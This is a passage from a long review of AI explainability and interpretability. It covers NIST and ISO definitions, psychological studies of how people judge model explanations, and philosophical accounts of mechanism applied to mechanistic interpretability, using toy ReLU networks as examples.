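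The report's rental example depends on the mechanism in the same way. A program rejects an applicant, and the interpretation is that the lack of a rental history makes the applicant a risk. The applicant can then establish a rental history, but this helps only if the program responded to the lack of one, which is a fact about the mechanism. If the program rejected the application because of the applicant's current address, a rental history won't help. US credit rules, which Broniatowski quotes, require lenders to "accurately describe the factors actually considered", so a reason that merely makes sense to the applicant would not be enough.

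Broniatowski considers the model that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low-risk because hospitals had treated such patients more aggressively. Broniatowski says that knowing this would help someone debug the model or decide whether to trust it, but might not provide meaningful information for the final decision about treatment. This seems wrong in the case that matters most. A doctor who reads "low risk" as "this patient can go home" would be making a dangerous mistake, and knowing why the model gave the low rating would prevent it.

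Expertise doesn't necessarily protect people from such mistakes. Broniatowski mentions that NASA engineers judged that foam that had struck the space shuttle *Columbia* posed no threat, because they had applied a model outside its valid range. The shuttle broke up on re-entry. In an experiment in *Is Ignorance Bliss?* (2023), doctors who judged heat maps of the image regions a medical model had used tended to check whether the maps highlighted the relevant anatomy. Students paid more attention to a score for how faithfully a map reflected the model. The doctors' approach would catch a model that relied on the wrong part of the body, but it could also lead them to accept a medically plausible map that misrepresents the model.

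Broniatowski proposes "grey-box" models as a middle way between giving users a full mechanism and asking for their blind trust. Human experts often can't describe every step of their thinking but can say how their decision serves its purpose, and Broniatowski would like AI systems to do the same. But a system can give a reason that suits its purpose without having used that reason. The antibiotic system could list side effects and resistance after every recommendation, whatever symptoms it had relied on.

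So an interpretation can safely leave out the mechanism when the right action would be the same whichever plausible mechanism produced the output. The check-engine light meets this condition if the driver's only choice is whether to visit a mechanic. The asthma model doesn't, because whether to send the patient home depends on why the predicted risk is low. Not every user needs to know the mechanism, but someone has to know enough about it to judge whether the condition is met.

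### Official definitions

NIST did not use Broniatowski's distinction consistently. Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021), in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, published the agency's principles five months later, with Broniatowski as one of the authors. They define an explanation broadly as "the evidence, support, or reasoning related to a system's output or process". The principles are:

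- **Explanation:** the system supplies such evidence or reasons.
- **Meaningful:** the intended audience can understand them.
- **Explanation accuracy:** they correctly reflect why or how the system produced its output.
- **Knowledge limits:** the system operates only under the conditions it was designed for, and when it is confident enough in its output.

Here, an explanation should be meaningful, whereas in Broniatowski's report meaning belongs mainly to interpretations. In the antibiotic example, the list of coefficients is accurate but means little to most patients. The statements about side effects and resistance are meaningful, and they count as explanations under the broad definition because they support the recommendation. But the regression didn't use side effects or resistance, so the statements don't reflect how the system reached its recommendation and seem to fail the test of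 accuracy. A designer who followed both documents would need to separate what the model calculated from what its designers added.

Phillips and colleagues accept that accuracy and meaningfulness can conflict, so they allow the measure of accuracy to depend on how much detail the audience needs. For example, a neuroscience professor might describe a new finding in detail to a colleague and more simply to a student.

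NIST returned to Broniatowski's distinction in its AI Risk Management Framework, voluntary guidance for organisations that it released in January 2023. In the framework, explainability concerns the mechanisms underlying a system's operation, and interpretability concerns the meaning of its output in the context of its designed purpose. The framework associates explainability with how a system made a decision and interpretability with why. This definition of interpretability leaves out the users' own goals and values, which were central to Broniatowski's. The omission matters to a refused applicant, because the bank designed its system for its own purpose, not the applicant's.

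ISO/IEC 22989, the 2022 international standard on AI terms, defines explainability as a system's ability to express the important factors behind its results in a way that humans can understand. According to a note in the standard, this is meant to answer the question "Why?", which NIST instead assigns to interpretability. A company could therefore give applicants a clear and accurate list of the factors behind a decision and call its system explainable under the ISO/IEC definition, while describing very little of the mechanism that NIST's definition is about.

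NIST once planned to write a guide to measuring AI systems that would address the confusion over these terms. The web page for its work on explainability, *AI Research* (2020), still mentions the plan, but as of March 2026 it carries a notice that NIST no longer updates the page. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for revising the Risk Management Framework to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change, but did not call for changing these definitions.

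### Measuring the two

Work on measurement has continued outside that project. In *Evaluating the Explainability and Interpretability of AI Systems*, Broniatowski, Reyna and colleagues propose testing the distinction on medical students and doctors, again with antibiotics. Participants would learn about one of two simple models in exact detail, as a gist from a computer scientist's point of view, or as a gist from a clinical point of view. A control group would see no model. Everyone would then decide whether to prescribe antibiotics to eight imaginary patients. The medical guidelines, an experienced physician's judgement and the model would agree on some patients and disagree on others.

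This is a better test than the misinformation experiment because it compares two kinds of gist and includes cases where following the model would be a mistake. But the researchers had not yet piloted it, so they reported expected results instead of findings. They expected experienced doctors to rely on gist and be less influenced by the model.

The NIST report proposes measuring interpretability and explainability by asking people to rate how well they understand a system's output and how the system produced it. The questions are consistent with one another, but the report acknowledges that such ratings can't reveal whether people have misunderstood. Researchers can also ask people whether they agree with particular gists, such as "better safe than sorry", and test whether those gists account for their decisions.

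The remaining measure is how often people's decisions agree with the model's, on the assumption that people will agree more often with a model they can interpret and explain. Yet Broniatowski and colleagues also expect people with a weaker grasp of the gist to defer to the model even when it is wrong. If both expectations are right, a high rate of agreement could reflect either good or poor understanding. Comparing cases where the model is right with cases where it is wrong could distinguish the two, since a doctor who understands what the output means for the patient should agree with the model less often when it is wrong.

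## How people judge and use explanations

Broniatowski relies on one theory of how people take in information, but psychologists have studied explanation in many other ways. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller surveyed more than 250 social science publications and concluded that everyday explanations are contrastive, selective and social.

### Why this and not that?

Explanations are **contrastive** because people who ask why something happened usually want to know why it happened instead of something else. Miller calls the alternative the *foil*, and gives the example of a program that identifies insects and spiders in pictures from features such as legs, eyes and wings. If someone asks why the program labelled a picture "spider" instead of "beetle", a good answer is that the animal has eight legs and beetles have six. If they ask "Why a bee instead of a fly?", the answer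 is that bees have a stinger and four wings, while flies have no stinger and two wings. Counting legs wouldn't help, because both have six. If they ask why the program didn't choose "octopus", the answer is that the program can only classify arthropods, which is a fact about the program and not the picture.

Contrast also makes the explainer's job easier, because answering a contrastive question requires knowing only what differs between the two cases, not every cause of the event. *Explainable AI* (2017), a shorter paper on the same research, credits this point to Peter Lipton, the philosopher who wrote about the orrery. For example, two contrastive questions about network A can be answered without mentioning all four weights. The network returned 3 rather than 4 because x was −3 rather than −4, and it returned 3 rather than −3 because the negative-side unit flipped the sign.

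Explanations are **selective**, meaning that people pick one or two causes out of a huge number. The causes of any event go back to the Big Bang, but most adults can explain to a child why a bouncing ball stops. People seem to find the important causes partly by imagining what would have happened without them. Gerstenberg and colleagues tracked people's eyes while they judged collisions between two balls, one of which might go through a gate. Participants' eyes followed the path that this ball would have taken without the collision.

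Miller adds that a statistical generalisation rarely satisfies people unless they also learn what causes it. In the spider example, someone asks how the program knows that spiders have eight legs, and is told that almost all the eight-legged animals in its training data were labelled "spider". This is a good explanation of the program's behaviour, because those labels caused the program to associate eight legs with spiders, but a poor explanation of why spiders have eight legs.

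Explanations are **social** because the explainer chooses what to mention based on what the listener seems to know. If we explain something a listener already understands, they may wrongly conclude that they don't understand it, as Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues (2019) point out in *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, a review for the US defence research agency DARPA.

Miller deliberately focuses on explanations of particular events, so the findings apply better to a refused loan applicant than to an engineer who wants to know how a network behaves in general. The findings also describe which explanations people ask for and accept. Miller says that biases influence which causes people select, so an explanation can match what people expect and still omit the cause they needed to know.

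### Simple explanations and mental models

Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) report in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* that the psychologist Tania Lombrozo found that people prefer explanations that are both simple and highly probable. These two qualities can conflict. Suppose a network misread a scan because of either one rare fault, with a probability of 1%, or two independent, common faults, each with a probability of 20%. The two common faults occur together 4% of the time, so the more complicated explanation is four times as likely. Someone who chose the simpler explanation for its simplicity would probably look for the wrong fault.

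People's preference for short explanations can also conflict with what helps them learn. Kulesza and colleagues varied how complete and accurate a recommendation system's explanations were. Lage and colleagues report that completeness was important for forming an accurate idea of how the system worked.

Psychologists call such an idea a **mental model**. Robert Hoffman, Gary Klein and others define it in *Measures for explainable AI* (2023) as a representation of how a person understands an event, process or system. A mental model of an AI system covers the user's task and goals as well as the software. Hoffman and his colleagues describe a simple sequence in which instructions give users a first mental model, experience and explanations improve it, and the better model leads to better performance and appropriate trust. They admit that the sequence is deficient as a psychological theory,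 but it is useful because researchers can test each step separately.

The sequence can fail partly because mental models are rarely complete or coherent, and people defend them. *Measures for explainable AI* uses the term "knowledge shields" for arguments that let learners keep a simple but misleading mental model despite evidence against it.

### The illusion of explanatory depth

People also misjudge how good their mental models are. In 2002, Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil published experiments on what they called the **illusion of explanatory depth**. *Understanding, fast and shallow*, a later paper on the illusion, describes the procedure:

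1. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding.
2. They rated how well they understood the workings of 48 things, such as zippers and can openers.
3. They wrote a step-by-step causal explanation of how four of them work.
4. They answered a question that required knowledge of the mechanism, and then read an expert's explanation.
5. They rated their understanding again.

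People rated their understanding lower after they had tried to explain. They overestimated their knowledge of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts (such as national capitals), stories (such as film plots) or procedures (such as cooking pasta), so the illusion isn't just general overconfidence. It also seems robust. Körner, Schütz and Petersen (2024), in *It doesn't matter if you are in charge of the trees*, found it again for devices in three preregistered studies with 607 people in total.

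One possible cause is that people confuse knowing how to use something with knowing how it works. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of someone trying to connect a phone to a wireless speaker who asks "How does this work?" They want instructions, not an account of short-range radio waves. Similarly, a person who knows only network A's rule can use the network perfectly, so they might rate their understanding highly.

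People rate their understanding of something lower after trying to explain it. *Broad effects of shallow understanding* reports three preregistered studies in which people who tried to explain one thing, such as a zipper, then also reported knowing less about unrelated things, such as how snow forms. This casts doubt on psychologists' long-held assumption that ratings fall because explaining something reveals gaps in what one knows about it, since thinking about zippers doesn't reveal gaps in one's knowledge of snow. Explaining may make people more modest in general, or make them use the rating scale more strictly. If either is true, the size of the drop doesn't measure how badly someone had misunderstood the thing they explained.

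### The same illusion with AI explanations

Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, adapted this procedure to SHAP, the method of rating how much each input contributed to an output. Participants played private lenders. They saw tables of 16 loan requests, each with a program's prediction of the risk that the borrower would miss a payment, and SHAP coloured each fact about the borrower according to whether it raised or lowered the prediction. The program was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees (here, 100). Forty people took part with a moderator present, and 107 took part online without one. They rated their understanding from 1 to 7 at several stages:

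| Stage | Average rating with a moderator | Average rating online |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing predictions without explanations | Not asked | 4.33 |
| After exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After writing down how the program works | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After a test of eight questions | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing their test results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

In the test, people predicted the program's output for new borrowers. They averaged 2.85 correct answers with a moderator and 2.66 online, compared with about 1.9 expected from guessing. So they learned something, but much less than their ratings suggested.

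Chromik and colleagues conclude that people fell for the illusion. Ratings from the group with a moderator support this, because they dropped as soon as participants tried to explain the program. The online group's ratings hardly changed until participants saw their scores, and people who learn that they got fewer than three out of eight questions right would probably lower their ratings even without the illusion. Online participants also spent less than four minutes exploring the program's explanations, compared with almost ten minutes in the other group, so they may have put less effort into writing their own explanations.

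The experiment also can't show whether SHAP helped, because nobody took the test without having seen the explanations. The online group's rating rose by 0.42 when they saw SHAP's output, but we don't know whether their ability to predict the program rose too.

Expertise may not prevent the problem. Chromik and colleagues cite an earlier study by Kaur and colleagues, in which data scientists and machine learning engineers took the visualizations from interpretability tools at face value and failed to use them to find faults. The philosophical paper *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* (2009) argues for taking seriously the possibility that scientists overestimate their understanding in the same way. This should worry people who study the insides of neural networks, since they often must judge for themselves whether they understand a circuit.

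### A clear model that didn't help

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) tested whether people who understand a model make better use of it. In four preregistered experiments, a total of 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model.

The first experiment randomly assigned 1,250 people to five groups. One group had no model. The others had a model that used either two facts about each apartment (its floor area and number of bathrooms) or eight, with or without a display of how much each fact added to the price. All four versions gave the same predictions for the ten ordinary apartments in the main test, so only the presentation differed. For each apartment, people with a model guessed what it would predict, saw its prediction, and then estimated the price themselves.

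| What people saw | Average error in guessing the model's prediction | Average gap between their estimate and the model's | Average error in their estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two facts, workings visible | $132,000 | $155,000 | $233,000 |
| Eight facts, workings visible | $261,000 | $164,000 | $248,000 |
| Two facts, workings hidden | $206,000 | $144,000 | $232,000 |
| Eight facts, workings hidden | $239,000 | $151,000 | $234,000 |
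| No model | – | – | $331,000 |

People who saw the workings of the two-fact model were much better at predicting its output. But they didn't follow it significantly more closely than people given an eight-fact model whose workings were hidden, and their own estimates were no more accurate. They would have done better by copying the model. Seeing the workings of the eight-fact model seems to have been worse than not seeing them, since the group that saw them had the largest errors of the four groups with a model.

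Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues then showed everyone an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so its prediction was far too high. The researchers had expected people who could see how much the model added per bathroom to correct the mistake better, but those people stayed closer to the model's prediction than the others did. The effect was small. The published test statistic implies that, after accounting for other factors, it explained about 1% of the remaining variation in how far people departed from the model. But it appeared again in a second experiment, in which 750 people saw prices scaled down to typical US levels.

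The effect did not appear in the third experiment, in which 1,000 people estimated all the prices by themselves before they saw any model. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest two reasons. Looking at a model's workings may have distracted people from noticing the strange apartment, and this was less likely if they had already studied it on their own. In the first two experiments, people could also see their guess of the model's prediction when they gave their own estimate, and may have stayed close to it. People who couldn't see the workings guessed a lower figure, apparently because they assumed that the model would allow for the odd layout. Their mistake about the model brought their own estimates closer to a sensible price.

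The fourth experiment, with 800 people, didn't ask them to guess the model's prediction. People who saw the workings still corrected the model less, so guessing can't be the whole reason. When a message warned people that an apartment was unusual, the difference between the groups disappeared. This makes distraction the more likely cause. It also means that visible workings don't have to make people worse at catching mistakes, since a designer could add a warning.

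The participants were online workers, not estate agents. An engineer fixing the model would need to know that it added $350,000 for a third bathroom in a tiny apartment. The experiments show only that this information doesn't automatically help someone estimate a price.

Explanations of single decisions can have a similar drawback. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) describes a study by Bansal and colleagues of more than 1,500 people, in which those who saw explanations were more likely to accept the AI's recommendations, including wrong ones. People working with the AI did better than the AI alone, but they might have done so without the explanations. The review also notes that user studies often give inconsistent results on trust, understanding and performance.

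### Which kinds of complexity slow people down?

Lage and colleagues studied what makes a model's rules hard for people to follow. They used rules about the food and medicine that imaginary aliens need, so that nobody could rely on what they already knew. They recruited 900 online workers but analysed the answers of only 367, mainly because many of the others had failed the practice questions. With the rules in front of them, participants each either worked out the recommendation, checked a recommendation, or said whether a change to the alien's situation would change the result.

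New concepts slowed people down the most. For example, a set of rules might define a new word for "sneezing or coughing, and feverish" and then use that word later. Each new concept added about six seconds to people's response times. Each additional line of rules added only about one second, and repeating the same condition in several lines had no statistically significant effect. Narayanan and colleagues had found a similar pattern in *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018). They tested 600 people, according to *EUCA* (2021), a later paper on explanations for ordinary users.

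People were faster when the rules spelled out a concept in full each time than when the rules used a name for it. The difference was about 13 seconds in the medical version and 8 seconds in the food version. Programmers usually name a repeated piece of code to make a program easier to read, but here people had to look up what the new name meant. A doctor who reads a rule about "fever" doesn't have to look anything up, so named concepts may slow experts down much less.

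None of these kinds of complexity had a clear effect on accuracy. Lage and colleagues think this is because they told people to put accuracy first, so that harder rules made people slower instead of less accurate. They also excluded people who couldn't answer the practice questions, which would hide some of the effect on accuracy.

These results are a problem for researchers who measure a model's interpretability by its length. Two equally long sets of rules can take different amounts of time to use, and shortening rules by inventing new concepts may make them slower to read.

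People also took between 9 and 21 seconds longer to say whether a change would alter the result than to work out a recommendation, and they made more mistakes. They naturally thought about what would have happened otherwise with the colliding balls, but people have a lifetime of practice with moving objects and no practice with rules about what aliens eat.

### How people read a saliency map

Most of these experiments measure whether a particular kind of explanation worked, not what people inferred from it. *A Psychological Theory of Explainability* (Yang, Folke and Shafto, 2022) proposes a theory of what people infer from saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most influenced a network. According to the theory, people initially assume that the AI sees images as they do. They then compare its map with the one they would have drawn to justify each possible answer, and become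 more inclined to think the AI chose the answer whose map is more similar.

The theory uses Bayes' rule. For an image x, a map e and a possible answer c:

P(c | e, x) ∝ P(c | x) × exp(−λ(1 − similarity))

P(c | x) is how likely people think the answer is before they see the map. "Similarity" measures how closely the map matches the one people would draw for that answer, where 1 is a perfect match. λ controls how strongly a poor match counts against an answer.

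For one image in the experiment, people had to say whether the network had answered "toaster" or "quill". Suppose, with invented numbers, that they initially give "toaster" a probability of 0.7. The map has a similarity of 0.8 to the map they would draw for a quill and 0.3 to the map they would draw for a toaster, and λ is 4. Seeing the map then multiplies the odds of "quill" by exp(4 × (0.8 − 0.3)), or about 7.4. This raises the probability of "quill" from 0.3 to (0.3 × 7.4) / (0.3 × 7.4 + 0.7), or about 0.76.

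Yang and colleagues tested the theory with 89 images, 59 of which the network had misclassified. In the main experiment, 41 people predicted the network's answers without maps and 46 with them. Other participants marked the regions they thought mattered for each answer. People without maps expected the network to be right 73% of the time, although it was right on about a third of these images. Maps made people's predictions about 14 percentage points more accurate when the network was wrong, but about 3 points less accurate when it was right. The theory's predictions for each image had a correlation of 0.86 with people's responses.

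This is impressive for a theory with one adjustable number, though the theory also starts from people's average answers without maps. The theory explains why even a perfectly accurate map can mislead. For the network that recognised horses by a watermark, an accurate map would highlight the watermark, which looks nothing like what people would draw for a horse. People may therefore conclude that the network did not answer "horse". In the experiment, maps made predictions worse for 33 of the 89 images.

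The benefit of maps also depends on how often the network is wrong. If the gain of 14 points and the loss of 3 points held elsewhere, maps would improve people's predictions on average only if the network was wrong more than about 18% of the time. With a more accurate network, users would have to decide whether noticing more of its mistakes was worth being wrong slightly more often when it was right.

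### Explanations that language models write

All of these experiments used linear models, a random forest, hand-written rules or an older image network. These systems are much simpler than current language models, so we can't assume that the effect sizes carry over. A language model can explain itself in ordinary language and answer follow-up questions such as "Why this rather than that?", which is closer to Miller's account of everyday explanation than a coloured table is.

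But fluent writing could also strengthen the illusion of explanatory depth. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) argues that when language models give advice in a confident tone, with examples close to the user's life, people easily feel they now understand their problem and stop checking. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that people may feel they already know whatever they can easily get from a search engine or an AI, and predicts that such illusions will grow as answers become easier to find.

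Both claims are plausible, but neither paper tests them experimentally. The claims are also mainly about people's understanding of the *subject*, such as a personal problem or a scientific question. A user might learn a lot about mortgages from a language model and still have no idea why it recommended a particular one. To test whether people understand the reasons for a recommendation, researchers could ask them to predict how it would change if the applicant's income or savings were different. One group would read the model's own explanation, another an equally fluent explanation of a different recommendation, and a third no explanation. If the first two groups felt equally well informed but predicted no better than the third, the explanations would have produced only the feeling of understanding.

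### What can a definition use as its test?

Researchers most often test explanations by asking people to rate them, asking people to make predictions about the model, or measuring the quality of people's decisions. A definition that mentions understanding needs a test of this kind, but the three tests can give different results.

Ratings are the easiest to collect. On the scale in *Measures for explainable AI*, people say whether they agree with seven statements, including that the explanation is satisfying and that it has enough detail. People can give high scores even when their understanding is flawed, as they can with the ratings that Broniatowski proposes. A good explanation can also get low ratings. *EUCA* describes a study by Cai and colleagues in which 1,150 people played a drawing game with an AI. People who saw similar drawings as explanations felt that they understood the AI better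 and thought it more capable. Examples that contrasted their drawing with other categories did not always have this effect, partly because they exposed the AI's limitations, which a careful user needs to know about.

The meaning of a rating can even change during an experiment. In *Better Together?* (2024), most novices rated their understanding of an AI system the same before and after they saw explanations of it, but told the researchers that their understanding had improved. The explanations had shown them how much more there was to know, so they had raised their standard for a good understanding. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, reports a case in which showing people a system's inner workings improved their measured understanding without significantly changing how well they thought they understood it. Ratings are a reasonable way to find out whether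 people will bother to use an explanation, but they can't show whether it meets a definition like Miller's, which requires people to understand the cause of a decision, not just feel that they do.

Asking people to predict an AI's outputs is a better test, if researchers choose the questions carefully. People who assume that an AI agrees with them will predict it well whenever it is right, even if they know nothing about how it works. So researchers should include cases where the AI makes mistakes and compare the results with those of people who saw no explanation. The questions also have to match the definition of interpretability. People can predict Network A's outputs from its rule alone, so if "interpretable" means that people understand a network's inner workings, researchers must also ask what would happen after an intervention.

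Better decisions are a poor definition of interpretability, even though they are what a hospital or a bank ultimately wants. In the apartment experiments, a warning message changed how well people corrected the model, although the model stayed the same. Some people may have corrected it better because they were wrong about how it worked. So better decisions may be a good reason to adopt a system, but they don't show that anyone understands the model.

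Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues instead regard interpretability as a property that researchers can't measure directly but that affects many things people do, and they think people's behaviour should decide what counts as interpretable. But if interpretability were a single property, we would expect its effects to rise and fall together. In their first experiment, showing people how the two-fact model worked made them better at predicting its output, left their ordinary estimates about as accurate, and made them worse at correcting a large mistake. It seems simpler to treat these as separate abilities. A company that calls its model interpretable could then say which ability it tested, on whom, and how much better those people did than others who saw no explanation.

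## Mechanism: what makes an explanation mechanistic

Someone who knows only that network A drops the sign of its input can predict all its outputs, but not what happens when a researcher silences one of its hidden units. They need to know the network's mechanism to predict that. Philosophers of biology have argued about what mechanisms are since the 1990s. AI researchers have borrowed the word but don't all mean the same thing by it.

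### Entities, activities and organisation

*Thinking about Mechanisms* (Machamer, Darden and Craver, 2000) defines mechanisms as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes" from a starting condition to a final one. Entities are the parts, and activities are what the parts do.

One of their examples is how an electrical signal changes the voltage of a nerve cell. At rest, the inside of the cell is about 70 millivolts more negative than the outside. A voltage change spreading along the cell repels the positive charges on a corkscrew-shaped part of a protein in the cell's membrane. This part turns and opens a channel. Another part of the protein bends into the channel, where its charges make the channel selective for sodium. Positively charged sodium ions then flow into the cell, making the inside less negative and eventually positive.

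Machamer and his colleagues insist that mechanisms include activities as well as parts, because parts produce nothing merely by existing. They say that penicillin's activity, rather than penicillin itself, cures pneumonia. If we draw a mechanism as A → B → C, the arrows stand for activities, and the explanation has a gap wherever nobody can say which activity an arrow stands for.

Philosophers have since proposed many other definitions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) reports that many now accept a "minimal" one, on which a mechanism consists of parts whose activities and interactions are organised so that they are responsible for a phenomenon. This definition no longer requires regularity, so a mechanism may work only once. Organisation is still required, and it distinguishes a mechanism from an aggregate such as a heap of sand, whose weight is just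 the sum of its grains' weights.

Network A comes close to being an aggregate, since its output is the sum of two activations. But it returns the absolute value only because one unit receives x and the other receives −x. If both received x, the network would still add the activations of two ReLU units, but it would return 0 for every negative number.

### Testing whether a part belongs

To find out whether a part matters, researchers usually use a test from the philosopher James Woodward. Roughly, x causes y if an intervention on x would change y, provided the intervention doesn't also change y by some other route. For example, Ayonrinde and Jaburi imagine that ice cream sales are higher on days with more shark attacks. Closing the beaches might reduce both, but it would be a bad test of whether the attacks affect sales, because it also keeps away the people who buy ice cream. Putting up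 shark nets would be a better test.

Woodward also proposed that a good model of a mechanism must describe organised parts, each following a rule that still holds when we intervene. We must be able to change one part's rule without changing the others'. The model must also show how the output would change if we changed the parts or their inputs. Our description of network A meets these conditions. If we set the negative-side unit to 0, the positive-side unit still computes ReLU(x), and we can work out the new output. Trained networks make this unusually easy because their weights stay fixed while we interfere with their activations, whereas a brain may reorganise if we damage part of it.

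Woodward's test is about causes, but a part of a mechanism doesn't *cause* the whole in the ordinary sense. Carl Craver therefore adapted the test to parts and wholes, and called the result **mutual manipulability**. Craver, Glennan and Povich, in *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited*, state it as three conditions that together are enough to show that a part's activity belongs to the mechanism for something a system does:

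1. The part is a part of the system.
2. Some change to the part's activity changes what the system does.
3. Some change to what the system does changes the part's activity.

The worm *C. elegans* backs away when something touches its head. If silencing a certain neuron stops the worm from backing away, and making the worm back away activates the neuron, then the neuron is part of the mechanism for backing away. A mechanism is always for something the worm does, rather than for the worm as a whole. The same is true of language models, so a claim to have found "the model's mechanism" is incomplete until someone says which behavior the mechanism produces.

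Network A's negative-side unit meets the conditions. Silencing it changes the output for −3, and changing the input from 2 to −3 raises its activation from 0 to 3. The second and third conditions rule out different kinds of parts. Suppose we add a spare unit that also computes ReLU(−x) but has an outgoing weight of 0. It responds to the input just as the negative-side unit does, but silencing it changes nothing. Conversely, cutting off the computer's power supply stops the network, but changing x has no noticeable effect on the power supply.

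Critics object that the third condition makes no sense. According to *A Note on Constitutive Relevance in Mechanisms*, Baumgartner and Casini argue that an ideal intervention has to change one thing independently of the other, which is impossible with a whole and its own part. Craver and his colleagues agree that wholes and parts don't cause each other, and quote David Lewis's remark that speaking a whole sentence doesn't cause speaking the first half of it. In their revised account, researchers match experiments on the whole process with experiments on the part, and the part is relevant because it lies on a causal path between the input and the output. This account suits neural networks because researchers can set the input and any activation exactly.

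### What AI researchers mean by "mechanistic"

Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, trace the term "mechanistic interpretability" to Chris Olah, who first used it publicly in a series of articles on image-recognition networks that began in 2020. Olah wanted to distinguish the study of circuits from saliency maps, which many researchers had come to distrust. The term has since acquired four meanings:

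- **Narrow technical:** research that explains a network through its causal mechanisms.
- **Broad technical:** any research that describes the inside of a model, including its weights or activations.
- **Narrow cultural:** any research from the mechanistic interpretability community.
- **Broad cultural:** any research on interpretability in AI, especially on language models.

A standard example of the narrow technical sense is the explanation of how a language model reads "ABABA" and predicts "B". The prediction depends largely on attention heads, the components that bring in information from earlier in the text. Some heads locate an earlier "A", and others retrieve what came after it. This combination is called an induction head. Showing only that some unit tends to be active on repetitive text would be mechanistic in the broad technical sense but not the narrow one.

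The cultural meanings come from the history of two groups. Language-processing researchers were publishing analyses of how language networks work internally by 2016, and held their first dedicated workshop in 2018. The group that called itself mechanistic began with image recognition, had close ties to AI safety, and moved to language models in 2021 with little contact with the first group. In the narrow cultural sense, only the second group's work counts as mechanistic interpretability, even if both groups run the same experiment. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, language-processing researchers now have financial and social reasons to adopt the label too.

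They also observe that current research under this label rarely refers to causality, so we can't infer from the label that a paper describes a mechanism in Machamer, Darden and Craver's sense.

Some researchers want an even stricter definition than the narrow technical one, requiring a mechanistic explanation to describe the complete causal pathway from input to output. Under this definition, the induction head would be only part of an explanation, which would also have to cover how the model identifies "ABABA" as a repeating pair and how it predicts "B" after attending to the earlier occurrences of "B". Saphra and Wiegreffe note that this definition would exclude most early work in the field.

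### Two networks with the same outputs

The narrow sense requires evidence about causes inside the network because outputs alone can't show which mechanism produced them. The network that computes 2 × ReLU(x) − x, with one hidden unit and a direct connection from input to output, is a simple example. Call it **network B**. It agrees with network A on every input, but not when we interfere with the unit that computes ReLU(x):

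| Network | Input x | ReLU(x) unit | Normal output | Output if the unit is set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 2 + 0 = 2 | 0 + 0 = 0 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 4 − 2 = 2 | 0 − 2 = −2 |
| A | −3 | 0 | 0 + 3 = 3 | 0 + 3 = 3 |
| B | −3 | 0 | 0 + 3 = 3 | 0 + 3 = 3 |

Networks A and B give the same output for every input, so we can't tell them apart by varying the input alone. Setting the unit to 0 when x is 2 distinguishes them. Setting it to 0 when x is −3 changes nothing, because the unit is already at 0. But if we set it to 2 when x is −3, network A returns 5 and network B returns 7. Whether an intervention distinguishes the networks therefore depends on both the input and the value we give the unit.

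Suppose someone explains network B by saying that one unit passes on positive numbers and another flips the sign of negative ones. Ayonrinde and Jaburi would call this explanation **behaviourally faithful**, because it gives the same outputs as the network, but not **explanatorily faithful**, because it doesn't match the network's internal steps. Rudin relies on the same distinction when she warns that a second model can agree with a black box on every output and still reach those outputs differently.

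People who only use the network may not care, but an engineer might want network B to return half as much for positive numbers. If the engineer believes the explanation that fits network A, they might halve the unit's outgoing weight. In network A, this would work, and the output for 2 would fall to 1. In network B, the outgoing weight would fall from 2 to 1, and the output for 2 would be 2 − 2 = 0. The network would then return 0 for every positive number.

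### Ayonrinde and Jaburi's four conditions

Ayonrinde and Jaburi's definition is close to the narrow technical sense. They count an explanation as a valid mechanistic interpretability explanation if it is model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable.

A *model-level* explanation is about the neural network itself, not the larger system that uses it. A language model returns a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word), and other software picks one. If a chatbot answers the same question differently because this software picks at random, the explanation is system-level. The model-level condition also excludes explaining a system's performance by reading the reasoning it writes out. Ayonrinde and Jaburi admit that the condition reflects the field's history more than any principle, since one could study the mechanisms of whole systems too. Its drawback is that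 systems are what act in the world, and several models working together may do things that nobody could explain by studying each one alone.

An *ontic* explanation refers to real things. "The aether pushed the bottle, and the bottle pushed the pen off the desk" describes a chain of causes, but it isn't ontic because the aether doesn't exist. Explanations that rely on useful fictions aren't ontic either. This condition concerns what an explanation refers to, so accepting it doesn't require accepting the ontic conception, which holds that explanations are themselves things in the world.

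Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that ontic explanations consist of "real, physical entities", but they also describe neural networks as "inherently abstract rather than physical". Taken literally, the two statements would rule out every explanation of a network. Their follow-up paper, *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), improves on this by requiring only "real entities within the model". A hidden unit's activation is real enough to qualify if anyone can measure it, change it and observe the effects.

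A *causal-mechanistic* explanation goes step by step from cause to effect without gaps. This excludes mere correlations (such as the one between shark attacks and ice cream sales), explanations by purpose, and explanations by general laws. For example, "metals expand when heated" explains why a metal rod got longer by appealing to a law. A causal-mechanistic explanation is that heat makes the atoms vibrate more vigorously, which increases the average distance between them. An explanation can also name real parts without describing any steps, as in "the cube is heavy because it consists of tungsten atoms."

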